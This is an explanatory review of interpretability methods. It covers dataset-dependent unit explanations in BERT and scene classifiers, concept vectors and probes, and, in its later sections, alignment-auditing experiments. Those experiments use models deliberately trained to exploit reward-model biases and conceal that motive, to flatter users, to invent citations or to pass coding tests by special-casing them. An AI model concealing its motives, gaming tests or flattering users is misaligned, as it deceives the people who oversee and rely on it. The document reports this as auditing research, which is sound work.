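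These tests can only distinguish between explanations that predict different activations on the chosen inputs. If every dog in the auditor's photographs wears a collar, removing the dog from the lawn also removes the collar. The activation would fall whether the unit detected dogs or collars, so she would need a photograph of the same dog without its collar to tell which it detected.

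## How the choice of dataset changes the answer

Dataset inspection and concept-based methods both rely on a dataset. Critics of dataset inspection object that the top-activating examples depend on the dataset used, and concept-based methods likewise need a probe dataset with pictures of concepts such as dogs or stripes. Two studies, one of each approach, kept the network fixed and changed only the dataset to see how much the explanations would change.

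### One BERT unit in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept one activation from the last layer, a list of 768 numbers that summarizes the sentence. They picked a unit and read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

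On the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to respond to song titles, because its top sentences asked what particular songs mean. On the passages from the question-answering dataset, its top sentences described dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. On the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. An auditor who had only one of these datasets would have found a neat explanation and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

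To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random.

| The ten sentences | Sets read | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
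| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, compared with one for a unit that represented the same thing in every dataset.

The most damaging result, in the second row of the table, is that a random direction's top sentences shared a pattern as often as a unit's did. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 units, and nobody expects it to stand for a concept, so finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences is no evidence that the unit is special. In image networks, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. The networks may really differ, but the tests also differ, because network dissection requires a match with an outline that somebody drew beforehand, while a reader can name any pattern she notices.

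### Why every collection shows a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier could usually tell from an activation which of the four collections a sentence came from, so the collections lie in largely separate regions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for each unit. Quora questions about songs lie near (5, 9), Wikipedia sentences about dated events lie near (5, −9), and nothing else in either collection scores above 4 on the first unit. That unit's top examples are then songs in Quora and dated events in Wikipedia. Both groups score about 5 on it, but they are far apart on the second unit, and the first unit needn't stand for anything that songs and dated events have in common.

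This explains why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, the researchers argue that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. They use the term local concept for a topic that clusters in this way but has no direction of its own. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. For example, moving along a global direction for mathematics leads to more sentences about mathematics from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where a particular dataset lies. If a direction's top ten sentences are all about mathematics, any of these three kinds of concept could be the reason.

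Word frequencies give a better idea of which directions are global. The researchers took 915 words and symbols common to all four collections. For each unit, they sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of unit-word pairs in a single collection. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within individual collections but only 1.9% in all four, so most of these relationships held in only some of the collections.

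The 1.9% is still well above chance, because the chance figure of 1.7% applies to a single collection. In 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency moved in the same direction in all four collections. If the collections were independent, multiplying their separate rates would give about 0.06%. So BERT probably has some global directions, though the words that track them most often include "can", "is" and "that", which wouldn't interest most auditors.

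Extreme sentences also distort the lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 units, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But removing those questions did not solve the problem. Differences between annotators also contributed to it, as one recorded 0.56 patterns per set on average and another 1.6.

These findings all come from a single small model, and mostly from one activation per sentence in its last layer. The researchers looked informally at two earlier layers and believed the same thing happened there.

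### One scene classifier and two sets of labelled images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the corresponding experiment for concept methods. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once using Pascal (10,103). Both datasets are part of the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled for network dissection.

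The simplest of their three methods looks for a short weighted list of concepts that reproduces the network's predictions. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Pascal also made "dog" an important concept for "cornfield". Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

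Next, Ramaswamy and colleagues used network dissection to label the units. Of the 123 units that passed the threshold on both datasets, about half got very different labels. One unit, for example, detected pool tables on ADE20k and horses on Pascal. The main text gives the number of such units as 60, but the appendix lists 69, which matches the 56% on their 2023 conference slides. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The count requires some judgement, since the appendix treats "car" and "bus" as very different but "runway" and "airplane" as similar.

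This is less surprising given that a unit's active region is the 0.5% of positions in the dataset where its activation is highest. Network dissection therefore also relies on top-activating examples, but it uses labelled outlines instead of a human reader to interpret them. If a dataset has very few pool tables, other content has to make up the rest of that 0.5%.

Another possibility is that the units are polysemantic and should have both labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both concepts. But the datasets often use different names for the same thing. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". In all 18 cases where the Pascal label is one of these three, the appendix gives it a score of exactly 0 on ADE20k, even for two units that detect cars there, probably because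 ADE20k has no label with that name. If so, the check was only half done for these units, and more of them may respond to both concepts.

For the last method, TCAV, the researchers used each dataset to train concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The vectors predicted their concepts well, on average ranking an image with the concept above one without it 92.0% of the time on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. (The paper's text gives the average as 0.078, but the 32 values in the appendix average 0.087.) Even the most similar pair, for "ceiling", reached only 0.267. The layer has 512 units, so two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, and the pairs were on average only a little more alike than that.

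### What a low cosine similarity proves

The two vectors for "rock" can detect the same thing even if their cosine is near zero, because many directions can separate the same examples. Suppose a layer has two units, and both have an activation of 1 when a photograph shows a rock and 0 when it doesn't. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both identify rocks perfectly in any dataset, although their cosine is 0.

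Something similar happens in real models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. Their datasets covered facts, definitions, logic, fiction, ethics and various kinds of lying. When they trained on all the datasets together, they found five directions at right angles to one another, each of which predicted truth well in every dataset.

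They also tested how well the cosine between two probes predicts whether a probe trained on one dataset will work on another. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation. A weighted version accounted for 98%:

(w₁ · Σw₂) / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, which measures how much each unit varies and how much the units vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For the two rock vectors it gives 1, because their scores are always identical. The 98% is less remarkable given that the probe trained on the test dataset's own kind of statement was nearly always right, so another probe with closely matching scores had to do well too.

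The obvious test for the scene classifier is therefore to run the Pascal vector for "rock" on ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues report how well each vector did on its own dataset, but they don't report this test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends the same kind of test for comparing two models, after finding that the angle between their directions was a poor guide to whether a probe from one model worked on the other.

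The Pascal vector could fail on ADE20k even if the network represents rocks the same way in both datasets. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier's weights depend on both the concept and everything else that varies in the data. Suppose a rock always raises unit A by 1 and doesn't affect unit B. In the first dataset, brighter photographs raise A and B equally, so the best classifier uses A minus B, which cancels out the brightness. In the second dataset, brightness is constant, but blur raises A and lowers B by the same amount, so the best classifier uses A plus B. The two vectors, (1, −1) and (1, 1), have a cosine of 0, and each would do badly on the other dataset, even though the network responds to rocks in the same way in both.

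Pahde and colleagues recommend a simpler vector, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, this gives (1, 0) in both datasets, as long as rocks are no more common in bright or blurred photographs than in others. They tested it by adding concepts to images, such as a timestamp to photographs of skin, and measuring how each image's activations changed. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an image network, the difference of averages was closer to the direction of this change than the classifier's vector was, though it separated the examples less well. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the change used as the benchmark is also a difference between activations. The method also doesn't help with confounds, such as the grass under most of the dogs.

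A low cosine matters most when the analyst uses the direction for something other than detection. Suppose the gradient g of a class score is (1, −0.5). The rock vector (1, 0) gives g·v = 1, and the equally accurate vector (0, 1) gives −0.5, so an analyst using TCAV would conclude that rocks support the class with the first vector and count against it with the second. Steering with the two vectors would also have opposite effects on the class score. Ramaswamy and colleagues' results are therefore a serious problem for TCAV scores but a much smaller one for detecting rocks.

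The similarity also varies a lot between concepts. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared probes for machine-written text across 16 datasets. The probes' vectors were very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks, and the probes transferred well. By contrast, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained probes for an object's orientation on two kinds of image and found a cosine similarity of at most 0.20 between their vectors.

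### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining that a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets seems to imply that toilets are easier to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the labelled concepts on the activations of an image network. They scored each classifier by how well it ranked images with the concept above those without it, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts were comparable.

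The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species. When another concept method was used to explain ten random scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts for each scene was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors.

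The comparison somewhat favours the scenes. Their scores came from the network under study, which had all its layers trained to recognise scenes, whereas each concept's score came from a linear classifier, sometimes trained on just over ten positive examples.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can't be correct unless its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a more reliable judgement. Suppose it detects toilets, showers and bathtubs, and each detector independently indicates whether the room is a bathroom with 70% accuracy. The majority would be right 78% of the time. The class would then be easier to learn than any of the concepts, even though the network used only those concepts. But the objection is reasonable for screen doors, because the network can hardly rely on them much if it can barely recognise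 them.

### Choosing and combining datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several datasets, which takes little effort and would have shown the flaw in every reading of unit 221. The datasets should differ in substance, though. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on 40 sets of sentences, each covering one point of grammar, and tested each probe on the other sets. The probes tended to do better when the training and test sentences were similar in length and shared more words. Some of what looks like a general grasp of grammar may therefore come from this similarity.

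Researchers can also train one probe on all the datasets together. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on every dataset did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. The researchers conclude that the model has a general direction for truth that the narrower probes did not capture. But a probe with thousands of weights could instead be adding together a separate direction for each dataset. Their steering results give this explanation some support, since steering with the general direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering with directions specific to one dataset made it better.

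Another remedy is to choose probe data that resembles the training data. To measure the resemblance, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a test in which they reset the scene classifier's last layer and retrained that layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The original layer would score 100%, so a low score is a sign that the probe images are a poor substitute for the training data. The retrained layer scored 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. The score was 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with test images from the same source as its training data.

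The researchers treat each figure as an upper limit on how much of the network any concept explanation from that dataset could account for. Part of the gap between ADE20k and Pascal may just reflect dataset size, because Pascal has about half as many images, with fewer than 20 training images for each kind of scene. A probe dataset that closely matches the training data can also share its confounds.

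If a language model's training data is secret, researchers could use text that the model generates, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes for training sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on text unlike the model's training data produced features that varied more between training runs and generalized less well to other datasets. Generated text should be closer to what the model learned, though some of what it learned will rarely appear there.

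### Concept datasets with fewer clues to the label

Researchers who build their own concept dataset can try to prevent label leakage, in which clues unrelated to the concept reveal whether an example is positive. For instance, if the sentences about ambition are all longer than the others, a probe can identify them by length alone. In *What are They Thinking?* (May 2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy that were meant to avoid this problem.

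The researchers began with 30,000 short extracts from old books and had GPT-4o write two new texts with the structure of each extract, one showing the concept and one not. For example, GPT-4o turned a line in which a woman says she wants the girls to understand something into "I aim to reach a million followers this year" for ambition and "I need the followers to see this" for its absence. The researchers removed pairs that named the concept, then had a language model label every text again and kept only the pairs whose labels differed. This model was right 92–98% of the time on examples that people had labelled. Each final dataset has between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

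Linear probes for ambition reached about 91% accuracy in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. When the researchers shuffled the training labels or scrambled the text, accuracy fell to around 50%. The drop shows that the probes learned something from the activations, but it can't rule out leakage, because shuffling the labels also makes a leaked clue useless.

The researchers also averaged the lists of numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer, when the model hasn't yet related the words to one another. A probe on this average reached 87%, so most of the answer could evidently still be predicted from word choice after the sentence structure was matched. That isn't necessarily leakage, since words like "aim" and "reach" are part of how people express ambition, but it means the model adds at most about four percentage points by reading the sentence as a whole.

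Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the model does add something in longer texts. For each concept, they generated 50 stories, each with 32 sentences and the concept in only two of them. The probe's average output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the average of all the activations so far showed no such pattern. But an average over a whole story would hide a two-sentence change even if the vocabulary of those sentences were enough to identify the concept. An average over the current sentence alone would be a fairer comparison.

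The negative examples are also rather easy. The instructions to GPT-4o ruled out texts that show the opposite of the concept, so the dataset for ambition shouldn't contain a text about a person who has given up on a promotion. A probe that responded to any talk of careers and goals could therefore do well. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check systematically for remaining clues, and that their test examples came from the same generator as the training examples. They didn't test the probes on examples of ambition collected by others.

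*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that sees only the text, on at least one dataset that the probe wasn't trained on. In its tests, probes for harmful requests clearly beat the text classifier on one dataset, but their advantage was much weaker on another.

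## Which approach helps people and auditors find things out

An explanation that is incomplete or changes with the dataset can still help someone predict a network's answers or find a fault in the network. Researchers have tested this with volunteers and with automated auditors, which are language models that investigate another model and report what they find.

### Concepts or examples?

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two sets of labelled images. They also ran a study with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant looked at ten photographs and predicted which of four scenes the network would name, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

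For each scene, one group saw ten photographs that the network had classified as that scene. The other three groups got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, with weights that add up to a score for each scene. In one explanation of "bedroom", a bed adds 4.2, a windowpane adds 0.8 and a sofa subtracts 1.3, so a photograph with just these three scores 3.7. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, and a computer updated the scores.

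| Explanation | Correct predictions (%) | Standard deviation | Concepts recognised (%) | Median time per photograph (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8 | 23.9 | 71.7 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 63.2 | 26.9 | 61.0 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 63.6 | 22.2 | 56.8 | 46.2 |
| Examples | 60.0 | 30.2 | – | 11.6 |

The concept groups did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, with around 31 people each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 8 concepts and examples runs from about 9 points in favour of examples to 18 points in favour of concepts. People given examples were faster.

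The test also gave the concept groups an advantage. The researchers used only photographs for which the concept scores give the network's answer if the participant ticks every concept correctly, so anyone who did that would have got 100%. They also counted the scene with the highest score as the participant's prediction, so someone could do well without any idea of how the network behaves, while people given examples had to work that out for themselves. Most of the concept groups' errors must have come from overlooking things. Anyone who missed the bed in the bedroom above would have given that scene a score of −0.5 instead of 3.7.

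Participants then saw how many of the network's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts could account for, and chose the one they preferred. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the 1,197 in network dissection. That limit seems sensible for explanations meant for the public, but it is based mainly on preferences. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and no group was given more than 32. The participants also had little experience of machine learning. The researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation if it is more correct, and an auditor probably would too.

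### One hidden motive, several sets of tools

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for, so predicting answers to a multiple-choice question doesn't resemble their work very closely. In an experiment from May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a more realistic task. It investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Researchers had trained the model to do whatever it believes will get a high score from a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. All the habits stem from this motive, which the model was also trained to conceal.

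The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the earlier paper that introduced this target. It could chat with the target and, depending on the run, search the training data, look at the active entries of a sparse autoencoder, or read sentences that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) generated about the activations. The researchers had trained both autoencoders on generic text that did not include the made-up research about reward models in the target's training data. At the end, the auditor reported the root cause and any of the habits it had found.

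Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The auditor won if it established that the target knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models. It could do this by finding either the made-up research or internal evidence that the target classed its own habits this way. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus agreed with them. The agreement isn't an independent check, because they adjusted the instructions on the same reports. They also added a clause that gives credit for internal evidence, because the grader from earlier work had given it too little credit. The clause seems fair, but it can help only auditors that have internal tools.

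The results depended heavily on what the auditor could search:

| Training data available | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|
| None | NLA descriptions made wins possible; the sparse autoencoder didn't help |
| Pretraining text only | Search alone did well; NLA descriptions added nothing |
| All training data | NLA descriptions raised the win rate; the sparse autoencoder didn't help |

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors without access to training data won 12–15% of the time with NLA descriptions and less than 3% without them.

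Auditors that could search only the pretraining text did better than those that could search everything. Auditors with data from later stages of training tended to assume that the fault came from there and spent their time on the wrong documents. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up research almost at once. So the simplest kind of dataset inspection worked very well, but the auditor had to look in the right place, and it helped that the documents stated the secret plainly. Anthropic points out that in real cases, the data responsible for misalignment might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

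In a typical win without training data, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations throughout the reply. Some descriptions identified the habit as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it could help the auditor find individual habits but not what they had in common.

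This is an advantage for NLAs, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The researchers had also read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found the target's concept of reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but never the motive. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

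The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so its own weights stored some information about the made-up research. An activation about chocolate in a recipe might have been enough to make it produce that information. This isn't a problem for an auditor who only wants to discover the secret, since she could copy a production model in the same way. But it makes the experiment weaker evidence that the activation itself represented the motive.

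The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. They mainly helped it connect a habit it had already noticed to the motive.

Earlier results on this target also show how much access to data matters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three human teams who could search the training data discovered the target's motive, while a fourth team that could only chat with the model did not. An automated auditor described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* succeeded 42% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different auditor and set-up, so their figures aren't comparable with the 42%. They note that the earlier auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data lacked the made-up research. The successful autoencoder may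 have worked mostly as a complicated way of searching the documents.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench, released in February 2026, covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia in discussions of policy, or inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour has four versions, which differ in whether the model learned it from documents or conversations and in how strongly the model resists confessing to it.

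The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. It usually found behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. The best additional tool was text completion, in which the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Text completion made no difference when the auditor had to write the openings itself, but success rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote a varied set of openings and returned all the results. The same kind of help made two other tools useful: having the target write the user's next message (53.2%) and supplying the first words of the target's reply (51.6%).

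The 58.0% is an average over groups of models with very different results. Text completion with the second model's help succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. The four groups are equal in size, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models that had learned from conversations. In the hardest group, which learned from conversations and resisted confessing most strongly, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

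Tools that use activations did less well. The researchers tested sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (which answer questions about an activation), two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and reads off the likely next words. For models that resisted confessing less strongly, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had learned from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% if they had learned from conversations. For models that resisted more strongly, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone, by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

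The strongest result for sparse autoencoders came from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw active entries about AI governance and criticism of governments, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two output-based tools. This model was also one of the twelve that the researchers used to develop their tools, so the results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

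### Why useful evidence often didn't help

A tool can reveal evidence of a behaviour without helping the auditor to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The auditor never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. Using a second model to generate many varied attempts removes this problem, which is probably much of the reason the second model helps.

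A tool could also distract the auditor. When the auditor could read summaries of tests by Petri, another automated auditor, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. With the summaries, the auditor asked the target about a third as many questions as usual, and in half of these runs it used them to follow up possible problems raised in the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with some behaviours. The auditor recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. However, its success on models that show strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

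Steering towards honesty was worse, with a success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these claims.

The auditor sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed an active entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This would help someone who already suspected cheating, but the auditor went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy.

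These failures partly reflect the limited ability of the auditor, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. The researchers expect the gap may narrow as auditors improve. People probably have the same problem, though. Someone who reads twenty top-activating examples still has to think of the right explanation, and a tool that gives her a hundred leads can leave her worse off than one that gives her three.

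### When the model gives itself away

Output-based tools can only find what appears in the outputs. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) measured how much this matters using 163 versions of a small Llama model with a bias in answering medical questions. Some versions favoured diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients.

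An automated auditor saw ten answers affected by the bias and could then question the model. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured how often the written reasoning explicitly used the bias when the model chose the biased answer. The more often it did, the better the auditor performed from outputs alone (correlation ρ = 0.79).

Outputs can still be useful when a model never mentions its bias. The auditor can change a patient's race or age and see whether the answer changes, which is the matched-pairs test. But a strong result for outputs may mean only that the tested models tend to give honest explanations. The figure is also less reliable than 163 models would suggest, because they are closely related versions with only three biases among them. Some of the correlation may just reflect that the race bias was the easiest to find and the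 age bias the hardest.

The value of internal tools depended on the bias. The researchers tried sparse autoencoder entries, steering towards honesty, and the Jacobian lens, which reads out the words an activation is poised to produce. All three helped the auditor find the race bias, but steering lowered its score on the age bias by 0.21.

Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers make a test model can change which tools seem to work. One set of existing models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car. When asked to explain its choice, one of these models gave no reason, which makes the job harder for an auditor who relies on outputs. In another set, of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their original general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). But among the models with the gender bias, the Jacobian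 lens revealed less in those that had kept more of their ability to chat. So damage done in training could make a tool look better or worse than it would on a model in normal use.

### Do the two benchmarks disagree?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a tool that used the model's internals succeeded where chat almost always failed, while in AuditBench the best tools used only the model's outputs. I think most of this apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks.

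The AuditBench auditor had to identify a behaviour, and trying many varied prompts is a good way to do that because a behaviour appears in the outputs under the right conditions. In the May experiment, the target had learned to conceal its knowledge of why it behaved as it did, and the auditor had to show that it had this knowledge. The two experiments agree fairly well on the part of the task they share, since NLA descriptions didn't help the auditor find more of the target's behaviours.

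Access to training data matters in both experiments, although only one varied it directly. The AuditBench auditor couldn't search any training data, but text completion may have partly substituted for this. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will probably write similar documents when it continues raw text, which would explain why text completion did so well on those models and so poorly on the others. In both experiments, the auditor may have done best when it came closest to reading the incriminating documents.

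The internal tools also differed. AuditBench didn't include NLAs, and its sparse autoencoder and activation oracle worked on activations from 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts involved AI regulation or programming, the relevant concept might not have been active. In the May experiment, the auditor could get the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the activations from that reply. AuditBench also didn't compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, a method that Sheshadri and colleagues cite as much better than prompting for inferring what the fine-tuning was about. Sparse autoencoders gave little or no overall benefit in either experiment.

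Running NLAs on AuditBench's models would be a more direct comparison. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes an attempt to do this. Describing every token wasn't feasible, so it used some of the tokens whose activations the NLA reconstructed most accurately, some of those it reconstructed least accurately, and some chosen at random. This selection could easily miss the important tokens, because in the May experiment the revealing descriptions appeared most often at one particular token.

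The success rates can't be compared. An auditor with ten guesses at a behaviour has a much easier task than one that must establish a hidden motive, so 12–15% on the harder task may be no worse than 35.5% on the easier one. Researchers also altered all the target models on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training.

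### Russian replies to English questions

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, a fault that nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions of one conversation that ended in a Russian reply. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker writing in a second language.

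The word "vodka" in the prompt doesn't seem to explain this, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

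Because the model seemed to focus so heavily on the user's "real" language, the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. A model trained on these would learn to detect faint signs that a user speaks another language and reply in that language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

The search of the training data matters here because NLA descriptions are often wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that started an NLA from deliberately implausible statements. This NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Anthropic's researchers could not have known from the descriptions alone whether their plausible explanation about Russian speakers was true.

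The faulty examples make the researchers' explanation much more likely, but the strongest test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether it stops switching languages. A simpler method might also have worked. An engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have immediately searched the training data for prompts paired with replies in a different language. The descriptions gave the researchers the more specific idea that the English prompts were translations, which they could check because they had access to the training data.
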